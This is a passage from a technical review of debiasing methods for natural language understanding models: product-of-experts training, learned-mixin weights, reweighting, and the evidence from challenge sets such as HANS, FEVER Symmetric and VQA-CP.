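If b equals P(y | x_B), the independence assumption holds and the labels are equally common, then p = P(y | x_R), the best prediction from everything except the bias features. Training such a model directly is usually impossible, because the bias can't be removed from the input while leaving the rest intact. Training with the product avoids this problem because the main model receives the whole input and learns a prediction with the bias divided out.

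For the dogs-and-cats pair, suppose the rest of the input supports neutral, with P(y | x_R) = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Multiplying by b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and normalizing gives about (0.06, 0.47, 0.47). This even split between neutral and contradiction is the right prediction for a training set where "not" signals contradiction. The main model alone gives neutral 80%, which is the better prediction where "not" has no such association. The developer therefore discards b, but could keep it and multiply it back in to restore the shortcut.

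The independence assumption is often too strong, and when it fails the main model can learn to counteract the bias-only model instead of ignoring the bias. Liu and colleagues' logit-correction method has a justification that doesn't need this assumption. It aims to maximise group-balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over every combination of label and bias feature so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. During training, they add to each logit the logarithm of how often that label occurs together with the input's bias feature. The overall frequency of the bias feature adds the same amount to every logit and cancels in the softmax, so this is the same as adding log P(y | x_B), the ideal log b. They show that if each input has exactly one value of the bias feature, the model that minimises this loss also maximises group-balanced accuracy. This is a weaker result than the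 one Clark and colleagues derive, since it concerns the main model's accuracy and doesn't establish that its predictions are free of the bias.

### Fitting the residual

He and colleagues arrive at the product from a common regression technique, which fits a simple model first and then trains a second model on the residual, the difference between the correct values and the first model's predictions. The sum of the two models then fits the data. They apply the same idea to a classifier by training the main model so that its logits, added to those of the frozen bias-only model, predict the label. With cross-entropy, this loss is the same as the product's.

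The gradient shows why "residual" is a fair name. When the main model is untrained, training pushes its three logits in proportion to the correct answer, written as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, minus b. For a contradiction containing "not", this difference is (0, 0, 1) − (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2), which is what the biased model left unexplained. For an entailment containing "not", it is (0.9, −0.1, −0.8). As the main model learns, q replaces b in the subtraction, and the residual becomes the error remaining in the two models' combined prediction.

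He et al. also assume conditional independence when they define dataset bias as a feature-label relationship that changes at test time. The residual is therefore worth learning only if the biased classifier has captured that relationship and nothing else.

### Reweighting the examples instead

A simpler way to use the bias-only model is to make biased examples count for less. The main model trains on its own predictions with the ordinary loss, and the developer multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on b_y, the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. Clark and colleagues use 1 − b_y as a baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues propose the debiased focal loss,

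−(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts biased examples. They use γ = 2, while γ = 0 gives ordinary training and γ = 1 gives the baseline from Clark and colleagues. A third option is to weight each example by 1/b_y. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, derive it from the observation that the ordinary loss averages over examples in proportion to how often each class occurs with each bias feature. Dividing by that frequency removes the association from the objective.

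The table applies each loss to the running example with b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The first three numeric columns show the push on the correct label's logit. The last shows the probability a model would end up assigning to contradiction if it could see only the word "not" and trained on the 80/10/10 split.

| Loss | Contradiction, p uniform | Entailment, p uniform | Entailment, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Contradiction given only "not" |
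|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 33% |
| Weight 1 − b_y | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 47% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 16% |
| Weight 1/b_y | 0.83 | 6.67 | 3.00 | 33% |

Weighting by 1 − b_y leaves part of the shortcut in place here, while the focal loss overcorrects. Only the product and the inverse weights remove the shortcut exactly. According to Xiong and colleagues, these two methods have the same optimum, P(y | x) / b. They also performed similarly in the experiments, with the uncalibrated product scoring 68.1% on HANS and inverse weights scoring 68.4%.

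Inverse weights are harder to train with, however. An exception to which the biased model assigns a probability near zero gets a very large weight, so Do and colleagues cap the weights and then rescale them to a maximum of 10. With a cap of 1,000, an example that the biased model predicts almost perfectly ends up with a weight of about 0.01. Since such examples make up most of the data, most of the main model's updates are tiny. Do and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with equal weights and gradually shifting to the final ones.

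The crudest form of reweighting is to remove every example that the biased model gets right. In the running example, this would delete the 80 contradictions and leave 20 hypotheses containing "not", so the word would always predict a label other than contradiction. He et al. tried this, using their bag-of-words model to choose which examples to remove. On the part of HANS that tests word overlap, removal lowered BERT's F1 for entailment from 67.2 to 5.4, while training with the product raised it to 80.8.

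These weights only change how much each example counts, not its text or label. If every hypothesis with "not" in the training data were a contradiction, "not" would predict contradiction perfectly under any set of weights. Reweighting therefore needs at least some bias-conflicting examples, and when there are few, it relies heavily on them.

Clark and colleagues showed a related weakness with a synthetic bias. They added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that named one of the labels but was correct only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled one label out. The bias-only model learned to split its probability between the other two, giving the correct label about 50% on almost every example. The weights 1 − b_y were therefore nearly all the same, and reweighting changed little. On test data where the token was random, accuracy was 68.1% without debiasing, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the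 product. Training on data with random tokens, which serves as an upper bound, gave 78.9%. The product did better because it uses the whole distribution b, not just b_y, so the bias-only model could account for the excluded label while the main model learned to choose between the other two.

Product-of-experts training also requires some examples where the bias feature doesn't predict the label. He et al. note that if the feature predicts the label on every training example, a perfect bias-only model reduces the main model's gradient to zero, so the main model learns nothing. A model trained in the ordinary way would learn the shortcut instead, but both would perform at chance on a test set where the feature is random. Sanh et al. found that accuracy with product-of-experts training dropped as the share of biased examples approached 100%, because so few exceptions remained.

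On real biases, neither approach is reliably better. With BERT on HANS, Clark and colleagues got 69.2% from reweighting and 67.9% from the product, though results varied widely between runs. On FEVER Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 66.3% from the product and 64.0% from the focal loss. On the hard part of SNLI, the focal loss improved BERT by 2.5 points and the product improved it by 1.6, but the product did slightly better with an older sentence encoder.

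### The cost in training data

Clark and colleagues point out that their own method in effect loses easy biased examples as training data, because the product is mostly right on them from the start. Many of these examples, like the pair about the open shop, could still teach the main model something. Ideally, they write, training would block the shortcut and still require the main model to solve these examples in another way. They suspect this would require a method that can regulate how the model solves each example, which a loss on its output can't do.

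Training times are consistent with the objection. He et al. found that their debiased models converged slowly, and trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

The discount would do little harm if a normally trained model solved the easy examples by the shortcut anyway. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether it does. They took examples that both an ordinary BERT and a biased model labeled correctly, deleted one token at a time, and recorded how much each deletion changed the correct label's logit. They counted an example as handled differently if the two models responded to different tokens, and set the cutoff for that difference using 1,000 examples that two annotators had judged by hand.

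On MNLI, the models handled about 32% of the easy examples differently, whether the biased model was hypothesis-only or a TinyBERT. On FEVER, they differed on about a third with a claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. In one pair, the biased model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used the verb "worked" in both sentences. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that discounting such examples wastes data, though they acknowledge that the main model could be using a different bias on them. They also found that the two models mostly relied on the same cues when the label was contradiction, so the discount may be better justified for the negation shortcut than for easy examples overall.

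Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, respond to the objection by changing the target and keeping every example at full weight. They first train a teacher model normally, then raise each of its probabilities to the power 1 − b_y and rescale. If the teacher gives contradiction 95% and the bias-only model gives it 80%, the new target for contradiction is about 51%. The main model trains on these targets, so it still learns that the pair is a contradiction, but with less confidence.

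With overlap features, this raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, close to the product's 69.2%, and left accuracy on the MNLI development set unchanged at 84.3%. With a hypothesis-only model, it scored higher than the product on the development set (84.6% compared with 83.5%) but lower on the hard set (78.3% compared with 79.8%).

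## Setting how much the bias-only model counts

The plain product gives the bias-only model's prediction the same weight on every example, even where the rest of the input shows that the bias feature is unreliable. Clark and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test that case, and the plain product closed only a little over half of the gap between ordinary training and training on unbiased data.

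### How the main model cancels the bias

In the Dependent dataset, each MNLI hypothesis had two added tokens, one at the start that named a label and one at the end. In 80% of the examples, the first token named the correct label with 90% probability and the hypothesis ended in "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the hypothesis ended in "1". The main model received the full input, but the bias-only model received only the first token, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups.

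Negation could behave similarly. "Not" in a hypothesis suggests a contradiction, but it is a much weaker clue when the premise also contains "not", as when both sentences state that a shop is not open. A hypothesis-only model cannot take the premise into account.

Over the whole training set, the first token is right about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓), so the bias-only model learns to give the label it indicates a probability of 79%. This is far too high for hypotheses ending in "1", where the first token is random and right only a third of the time. To reduce the loss, the main model learns to detect which label the token indicates and to lower its own probability for that label. If it could use only the two tokens, it would give about 6% to the indicated label and 47% to each of the others, because multiplying these by b and renormalizing gives one third each.

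The main model could also use the sentences, so the actual effect was smaller. For hypotheses ending in "1", the main model gave the named label 22.5% on average, where an unbiased model would give about 33%. During training, this compensated for the bias-only model and made the combined prediction more accurate. The main model still compensates after the developer discards the bias-only model, so it is biased against whatever label the token names.

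The cause is the product's assumption that the bias feature and the rest of the input are independent given the label. They are dependent here because, even when the label is known, the last token indicates how likely the first token is to match it. Hypotheses ending in "0" have the opposite problem. Their first token is right 90% of the time and b is too low, so by the same calculation the main model would settle at 55% for the label that token names and keep part of the shortcut.

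### A weight for each example

Clark and colleagues responded by letting the weight vary. Their learned mixture (which they call "learned-mixin") computes the combined prediction as

q = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

where g(x) is a bias weight for the input x. Multiplying log b by g is the same as raising each of the bias-only model's probabilities to the power g and rescaling. A weight of 1 gives the plain product and a weight of 0 removes the bias-only model. With b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), a weight of 0.5 softens the prediction to about (0.21, 0.21, 0.59), and a weight of 2 sharpens it to about (0.015, 0.015, 0.97).

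The weight comes from the main model's last hidden layer, the vector h that it computes just before its logits:

g(x) = softplus(w · h), where softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a))

The vector w is learned along with the rest of the main model. The softplus function keeps g positive, because a negative weight would reverse the bias-only model's prediction.

On the Dependent data, g fell to 0.00 when the indicator was "turned off", which presumably means the examples with a random token, and averaged 1.91 on the rest. Because the bias-only model was switched off where it was unreliable, the main model had nothing to cancel, and it gave the named label a probability of 34.5% on average, close to the unbiased 33%. A weight above 1 makes sense for the other examples, because b gives the named label a probability of 79%, while the token is right 90% of the time. A weight of about 1.45 would make up the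 difference, so the learned 1.91 is somewhat higher than necessary.

The table compares accuracy (%) on Dependent with accuracy on Indicator, a simpler dataset that has only the first token, which is correct 80% of the time. In the "random" columns the token carries no information at test time, and in the "biased" columns it is as reliable as in training.

| Training method | Indicator, random | Indicator, biased | Dependent, random | Dependent, biased |
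|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.36 | 86.49 | 63.23 | 87.90 |
| Plain product | 76.27 | 81.32 | 71.85 | 84.98 |
| Learned mixture | 76.29 | 81.35 | 75.75 | 77.70 |
| Learned mixture with entropy penalty | 76.77 | 77.65 | 75.79 | 76.65 |
| Training on random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 | 78.86 |

On Indicator, where the independence assumption holds, the learned mixture does no better than the plain product. On Dependent, it scores about 4 points higher. The plain product's main model also kept much of its reliance on the shortcut. It scored 6 points higher on biased test data (last column) than a model trained on random tokens, which it could only do by using the token.

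The right weight isn't known for real data, but the learned values look sensible. On VQA-CP, the weight had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the accuracy of the bias-only model's prediction. The weight was 5.61 for one "How many…" question where the usual answer of 2 was correct, and 0.17 for another where the answer was 17 birds.

### Keeping the weight above zero

If the weight g is learned, debiasing can fail in a new way. The main model sees the whole input, so it can learn the shortcut itself while g falls to zero. The combined prediction is then just p, as in ordinary training. The loss depends only on the combined prediction, so it can be as low as when the bias-only model supplies the shortcut.

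Training also has little tendency to undo the collapse. The gradient of the loss with respect to g is

Σₖ qₖ log bₖ − log b_y

Once the main model has learned how often each label occurs with the bias feature, the two terms are equal on average over examples with that feature, so training does not raise the weight those examples share back up.

Clark and colleagues saw this happen in question answering. On SQuAD, with the filtered TF-IDF model, g averaged 0.13, and the main model scored no better on the adversarial test than it did without debiasing. On the version of TriviaQA-CP without location questions, g averaged 0.25.

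To prevent the collapse, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the entropy of softmax(g(x) · log b). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With three labels, it peaks at about 1.10 when all are equally likely, as they are when the weight is 0. With b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the entropy is 0.64 at a weight of 1 and 0.16 at a weight of 2, so larger weights reduce the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the average weight to 5.16 on SQuAD and 5.01 on TriviaQA-CP. They attribute the high values to the SQuAD bias-only model, which is so weak that the main model can often multiply its prediction by a large weight.

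The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it also raises the weight where the bias-only model is wrong. For the 17 birds, the weight rose from 0.17 to 1.95. This loses some of the selectivity that motivated a separate weight for each example, so the penalty's strength has to balance that loss against the risk that g collapses. The chosen strengths ranged from 0.005 on the synthetic data, where g didn't collapse and the penalty was unnecessary, to 2.0 on SQuAD. Clark and colleagues had no validation data with a similar shift, so they chose these values by performance on the test set. They acknowledge this as an important caveat, and the scores with the penalty are probably somewhat inflated as a result.

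In their 2020 follow-up, Clark and colleagues addressed the independence assumption more directly. They train a small and a large model together, and each produces a short list of scores for the input. For every batch, they fit a separate classifier to each list to predict the label as well as it can on its own, and only then multiply the two predictions. If both lists contain the same clue, the product counts it twice and the loss rises, which pushes the models to remove the clue from one of them. Fitting the classifiers separately also discourages the cancellation seen on the Dependent data. A classifier fitted to predict the label by itself wouldn't predict 6%, 47% and 47% for a random token, because that prediction is useful only as a correction to another model.

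### One weight for the whole training set

A simpler option is to use a single bias weight, α, for all examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues introduced one when they trained models on SNLI and tested them on twelve other datasets. They reasoned that the right amount of debiasing would differ between datasets because each shares SNLI's biases to a different degree. They don't give a formula for α, but the natural form is softmax(log p + α · log b).

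The gradient on each logit is still the combined prediction minus the correct answer, so α affects it only by changing the combined prediction. The table shows the running example under different weights, with b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for a hypothesis containing "not". The two middle columns give the push on the correct label's logit when the main model is untrained. The last column gives the probability of contradiction that a main model would settle at if it saw only the word "not" and the labels were split 80/10/10.

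| Bias weight α | Push when the label is contradiction | Push when the label is entailment | Contradiction given only "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 6% |

Raising α shrinks the updates from examples that follow the shortcut and enlarges those from exceptions. It also increases the margin by which the main model must score entailment above contradiction before the product ranks entailment higher, from log 8 at α = 1 to 2 log 8 at α = 2. Lowering α moves training back towards the ordinary loss. If b is calibrated and the independence assumption holds, α = 1 removes the shortcut, and any higher value teaches the main model to treat "not" as evidence against contradiction.

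A fixed weight can also correct a badly calibrated bias-only model. The temperature scaling tested by Xiong and colleagues, with divisor T, is the same as setting α to 1/T. They chose T to make b match the training data, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose α by accuracy on labeled development data from each target dataset. These aims can conflict. If "not" signals entailment in the target data, a weight above 1 may score best there, even though it gives the main model a reversed shortcut.

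For BERT, they tried seven weights from 0.4 to 5, excluding 1. With the best weight for each dataset, the product improved accuracy on ten of the twelve datasets by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Accuracy fell by less than a point on the two MNLI test sets, where they expected no gain because MNLI's biases are so similar to SNLI's. They don't report which weights they selected, so their results don't show whether the target datasets needed more or less debiasing than the plain product provides. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) recommended a value of 1.5, but that value controls how much each example's loss counts, and the figure comparing settings is labeled as simulated.

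The weight can also change during training. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a biased model that probably captured several biases, so the product discounted many examples. To recover some of that training data, they lowered the weight steadily from 1 at the start to 0.8 at the end. Accuracy on the MNLI development set rose by 1.2 points, while accuracy on HANS fell by 1.7.

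They also tested how low the weight could go, using reweighting instead of the product, on a task where the model decides whether two questions are paraphrases. Final weights as low as 0.6 gave a reasonable compromise, but a final weight of 0 returned the model's scores to those of ordinary training. A main model can therefore still learn the shortcut late in training if the bias-only model no longer has any weight.

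### When the bias-only model is right for good reasons

All of these weights multiply a prediction, and none of them depends on how the main model reaches its own prediction. They therefore don't address the objection that an example isn't necessarily biased just because the bias-only model gets it right. Clark and colleagues saw an extreme case of this problem when they froze a fairly strong small model and used it as the bias-only model in a plain product. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. Sanh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made their weak learner too large.

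Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that the two models often rely on different words in examples both get right. In FEVER, many of these examples had the "supports" label and few had "refutes". They therefore propose discounting "supports" examples less, although they didn't train a model this way.

*Guide the Learner* instead compares the two models on each example and uses the product only to the extent that they rely on the same words. The method measures how much each token contributes to a model's prediction by multiplying the token's input vector by the gradient of the predicted label's logit and taking the length of the result. This gives one list of scores for each model. The cosine similarity of the lists, ρ, is near 1 if both models depend mainly on the same tokens and near 0 if they depend on different ones. The loss is

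ρ* · (product loss) + c · (1 − ρ*) · (ordinary loss)

where c is a constant and ρ* is an adjusted similarity, ρ raised to the power q_y^β. Here q_y is the combined probability of the correct label, and β is another constant. Suppose that the similarity is 0.3 and β is 1. If the product gives the correct label 90%, ρ* is about 0.34, so most of the weight goes to the ordinary loss and the main model can learn from the example as usual. If the product gives it only 10%, ρ* is about 0.89 and the product loss dominates. The similarity therefore matters most on examples that the product already gets right, which are the ones that the plain method would largely waste.

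The results, averaged over six runs, are modest. With TinyBERT as the biased model, accuracy was 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% on the MNLI development set, compared with 68.0% and 81.1% for the plain product. For FEVER, the biased model was a claim-only BERT, so the comparison covered only the words of the claim. Accuracy on FEVER Symmetric was 67.0% with the similarity term and 65.2% with a fixed mix of the two losses. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, and the fixed mix did slightly better on the ordinary development set. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding back the ordinary loss, as Sanh and colleagues had done.

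The method also assumes that if the main model uses different words from the biased model, it is using better ones. If the main model relies on a second shortcut that the biased model hasn't learned, the similarity will be low and the ordinary loss will reinforce that shortcut.

### What remains after training

Each of these weights changes the loss, and so the main model's parameters, but none appears in the finished model's prediction, which is p alone. If a model was trained with α = 0.5 and a user wants the behaviour of α = 1, the developer has to train another model. In the transfer experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, choosing a different weight for a target dataset meant choosing a different trained model.

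The learned weight g(x) gives the developer no control at test time, because it only scales log b and the developer has already discarded b. The main model computes g from its hidden layer for each input, so adding an instruction such as "ignore negation words" could change g, but that change would not affect the prediction. Training fits g to how reliably the bias feature predicts the label, and Clark and colleagues' data contained no instructions, so g could not learn to follow them. A developer who wants to adjust the weight later has to keep the bias-only model.

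## Measured gains, accuracy costs and what the model still encodes

Once the developer discards the bias-only model, the main model answers by itself. Researchers score it on both a challenge set, where the bias no longer predicts the right answer, and ordinary data, because the first score can rise while the second falls.

### The results from 2019

The table gives both scores for the plain product in the first experiments. Most scores are accuracies in percent, but those for Adversarial SQuAD are F1 and those for TriviaQA-CP are exact match, the share of answers identical to a correct one. BERT was among the strongest models of the time. The other main models are older designs, except for BottomUpTopDown, which answers questions about pictures.

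| Challenge set | Main model | Challenge score, ordinary training | Challenge score, product | Ordinary score, ordinary training | Ordinary score, product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER Symmetric | BERT | 56.49 | 66.25 | 85.99 | 86.46 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| HANS | BERT | 61.88 | 66.31 | 84.51 | 84.19 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| HANS | BERT | 62.40 | 67.92 | 84.24 | 82.97 | Clark and colleagues |
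| HANS | Co-attention network | 50.58 | 53.69 | 78.73 | 76.63 | Clark and colleagues |
| SNLI hard | BERT | 80.53 | 82.15 | 90.53 | 90.11 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| SNLI hard | InferSent | 68.91 | 73.69 | 84.24 | 80.35 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| MNLI hard | BERT | 77.55 | 79.23 | 84.53 | 84.85 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| VQA-CP | BottomUpTopDown | 39.18 | 39.93 | not reported | not reported | Clark and colleagues |
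| Adversarial SQuAD | Modified BiDAF | 42.54 | 47.17 | 80.61 | 78.63 | Clark and colleagues |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | Modified BiDAF | 41.23 | 44.42 | 59.27 | 60.02 | Clark and colleagues |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | Modified BiDAF | 39.69 | 40.58 | 55.26 | 55.20 | Clark and colleagues |

The challenge score rose in every row, by 0.8 to 9.8 points, and the ordinary score fell in seven of the ten rows that have one. Clark and colleagues find the losses unsurprising because the biases they remove help on ordinary data.

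Weaker main models tended to lose more accuracy. On the ordinary SNLI test set, product-of-experts training lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.4 points and InferSent's by 3.9. These averages understate the loss on easy examples, because the hard set makes up about a third of the ordinary test set. InferSent's scores imply that its accuracy on the other two thirds fell from about 92% to 84%, while BERT's fell by only a point or two. When training discourages the shortcut, BERT probably still reaches the right label by other means more often than InferSent does.

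On VQA-CP, the plain product gained less than a point, about as much as reweighting. The learned mixture, which sets a separate bias weight for each question, reached 48.7%. Adding the entropy penalty raised this to 52.1%, 13 points above ordinary training and almost 10 above the best earlier method. The penalised mixture also had the highest score on Adversarial SQuAD (51.8) and on the location questions in TriviaQA-CP (47.8). However, it lost more accuracy on ordinary data, dropping 4.7 points on SQuAD compared with 2.0 for the plain product.

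No method was best on every benchmark. With BERT on HANS, simple reweighting beat both the plain product of experts and the penalised mixture, which scored 66.2%. But on Adversarial SQuAD, reweighting scored a point below ordinary training.

The largest gain in the table, on FEVER Symmetric, was smaller when other groups repeated the experiment. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, reimplemented the joint training with a claim-only model and found that accuracy rose from 56.0% to 61.9%, averaged over five runs. Xiong and colleagues had found almost the same increase with a frozen claim-only model, but lost about three points on ordinary data. A gain of about six points is therefore a safer estimate than ten, and the original experiment may not be typical in showing no loss on ordinary data.

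The HANS averages don't show how much of the shortcut remains. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, BERT with ordinary MNLI training got 6.5% right on pairs where the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise but doesn't follow from it. Product training with overlap features raised this to 17.4%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same training helped much more on pairs that share words in a different order, raising accuracy from 38.9% to 65.3%.

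### Protection against one bias at a time

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that debiasing BERT against hypothesis cues alone did not improve its accuracy on HANS. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with ordinary training, but the baseline's standard deviation was 1.9 points, so the result is better evidence that the training gave no protection against overlap than that it did harm. Debiasing against overlap raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI by only 0.4 points.

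The joint product, which uses a bias-only model for each of the two biases, scored 78.6% on the hard set, compared with 77.6% for ordinary training and 79.2% for debiasing against hypothesis cues alone. On HANS it scored 68.0%, higher than either model debiased against a single bias. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected targeting both biases to score slightly lower than targeting one, but this happened only on the hard set.

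In that experiment the developers knew about both shortcuts. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied what happens when a dataset has another shortcut that nobody has noticed. They built six two-label tasks, three with pairs of number sequences and three with pairs of English sentences, and planted two cues in each. The known cue was a particular token, such as an added "1" in one of the sequences. The hidden cue was a match between the two parts of the input, such as the same last number in both sequences. The bias-only predictions used only the known cue.

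Reliance on a cue here means how often the model predicted the label that the cue suggested. The cue was unrelated to the correct answer in this test, so a model that ignored it would score about 0.5 and a model that always followed it would score 1. The table compares ordinary training with product-of-experts training for BERT, averaged over five runs. The last column gives accuracy on test examples that contain neither cue.

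| Task | Reliance on known cue | Reliance on hidden cue | Accuracy without cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0 → 80.8 |
| Check whether sums are divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9 → 50.0 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 70.1 |
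| Evaluate "and" and "or" statements | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100.0 → 93.8 |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 50.6 |

In all six tasks, product-of-experts debiasing removed reliance on the known cue, but the model's reliance on the hidden cue rose. A developer who tested only for the known cue would have counted all six as successes. In the divisibility and pronoun tasks, the model couldn't solve the problem with or without debiasing, so the hidden cue was the only useful pattern it could find.

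The model may not have learned all of this extra reliance on the hidden cue during debiasing. Reliance on the hidden cue is measured by averaging over examples where the known cue suggests the opposite label, so a model that used both cues but gave priority to the known one would score fairly low on the hidden one until debiasing removed the known cue's influence. Even so, the finished model follows a shortcut its developer doesn't know about.

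Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue, leaving the known cue as the only planted shortcut. Product training raised accuracy on comparing first numbers from 86.7% to 95.2%, but lowered it on comparing sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%. They conclude that debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, and can't be expected to help when the model can't learn the task.

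In further tests on the synonym task, more training data made the product better at suppressing the known cue, while more incorrect labels increased reliance on the hidden one. The overall pattern was the same with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT. The tasks are artificial and have at most two planted cues, so they show that the switch can happen but not how often it does in real datasets.

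### How far to trust the challenge sets

Tuning the entropy penalty on the test set probably inflated the 13-point gain on VQA-CP. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show how much such tuning can add. Their focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS with its default setting and 72.0% when they tried five settings and kept the one that did best on HANS, though accuracy on MNLI fell by a further 1.2 points. They tuned it this way for a fair comparison with the penalised mixture, and reported both results.

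Results also vary enough between training runs to obscure many comparisons. Mendelson and Belinkov trained ordinary BERT models on MNLI, and these averaged 38.9% on the reordered-word pairs in HANS, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Scores on the whole of HANS vary less, but the 1.9-point variation that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured for their baseline is still larger than the gap Clark and colleagues found between reweighting and the product of experts. Clark and colleagues suspected that combining models made the variation worse.

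Some challenge sets reverse the bias, so a model can score higher on them by learning the opposite shortcut. On VQA-CP, a model could improve its score by treating "tennis" as an unlikely answer because it was common in training, without making any more use of the image. An overconfident bias-only model or too high a bias weight can cause this overcorrection.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) calls the use of VQA-CP an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. It identifies three major flaws in how researchers design methods for VQA-CP and run experiments on it, and argues that these amount to "subtly cheating" on the test. The usual check on ordinary data doesn't reveal the problem, because researchers typically retrain the model for that check on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly distributed. The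 paper concludes that the value of many published methods is in question.

The hard parts of SNLI and MNLI have the same problem, since a model can also raise its score there by opposing the hypothesis cues. On HANS, a model that learned to associate overlap with non-entailment would lose on the entailed pairs what it gained on the non-entailed ones, so reporting accuracy on each half reveals the problem. On FEVER Symmetric, a model gains nothing by following or opposing the cues in the claim. The moderate gains there are therefore better evidence that debiasing works than the larger gains on VQA-CP.

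### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and older models. In 2026, Mathew tested debiased training on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters. Debiasing lowered test accuracy from 89.30% to 89.10%. The debiased model predicted the same label as a hypothesis-only model on 45.00% of test examples, down from 49.85% before debiasing. On 150 test examples with both a negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

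Mathew calls the method a product of experts, but it is a form of reweighting. The bias-only model's prediction never enters the combined output. Instead, the developer multiplies each example's loss by

w = 1 / (c^λ + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, ε is a small constant and λ sets the strength of debiasing. The weights are then divided by their average.

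This weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, not on whether it is right. With b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and the recommended λ = 1.5, a typical contradiction containing "not" gets a weight of about 1.4 before the division, and so does "I don't love cats". An example that leaves the hypothesis-only model undecided gets about 5.2. Hypotheses with "not" therefore count for less overall, but contradictions still outnumber the exceptions among them by the same ratio. A model that could see only the word "not" would still learn to give contradiction a probability of 80%, whereas training with the product would lower that to a third.

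The study gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The agreement results can't be based on the higher figure. If one model is right on 57.7% of the test examples and another on 89.1%, both must be right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement of 45%. With the lower figure, a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so the debiased model's 45% agreement is close to what a developer would want.

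Dataset bias also remains a problem for much larger models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested models with up to about 200 billion parameters on data that combined three or five biases. Larger models generally did better, and existing debiasing methods generally improved on ordinary prompting, but performance was poor with five biases. The best-performing methods were called BC and CAL, and neither is a product of experts, so the study does not show whether product training would help models of this size.

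### What a probe can still find

All of these tests measure a model's answers. A model that has stopped treating "not" as a sign of contradiction might still encode the word internally, and Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether debiased models do. A trained classifier first turns the input into a vector, called its representation, and then an output layer turns that vector into a score for each label. They removed the output layer, kept the rest of the model fixed, and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the vectors.

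Three probes each tested for a different biased property of the input: whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negative words, whether all its words appeared in the premise, and whether it was a subsequence of the premise. Half of the examples had the property, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how easily the information can be extracted, so they also measured compression. This measure is based on the number of bits needed to send the yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. A probe that predicts the labels well reduces the number of bits, and reduces it further if it needs few examples to learn. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so a value of 1 means the probe doesn't help, and a value of 4 means each label takes a quarter of a bit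 on average.

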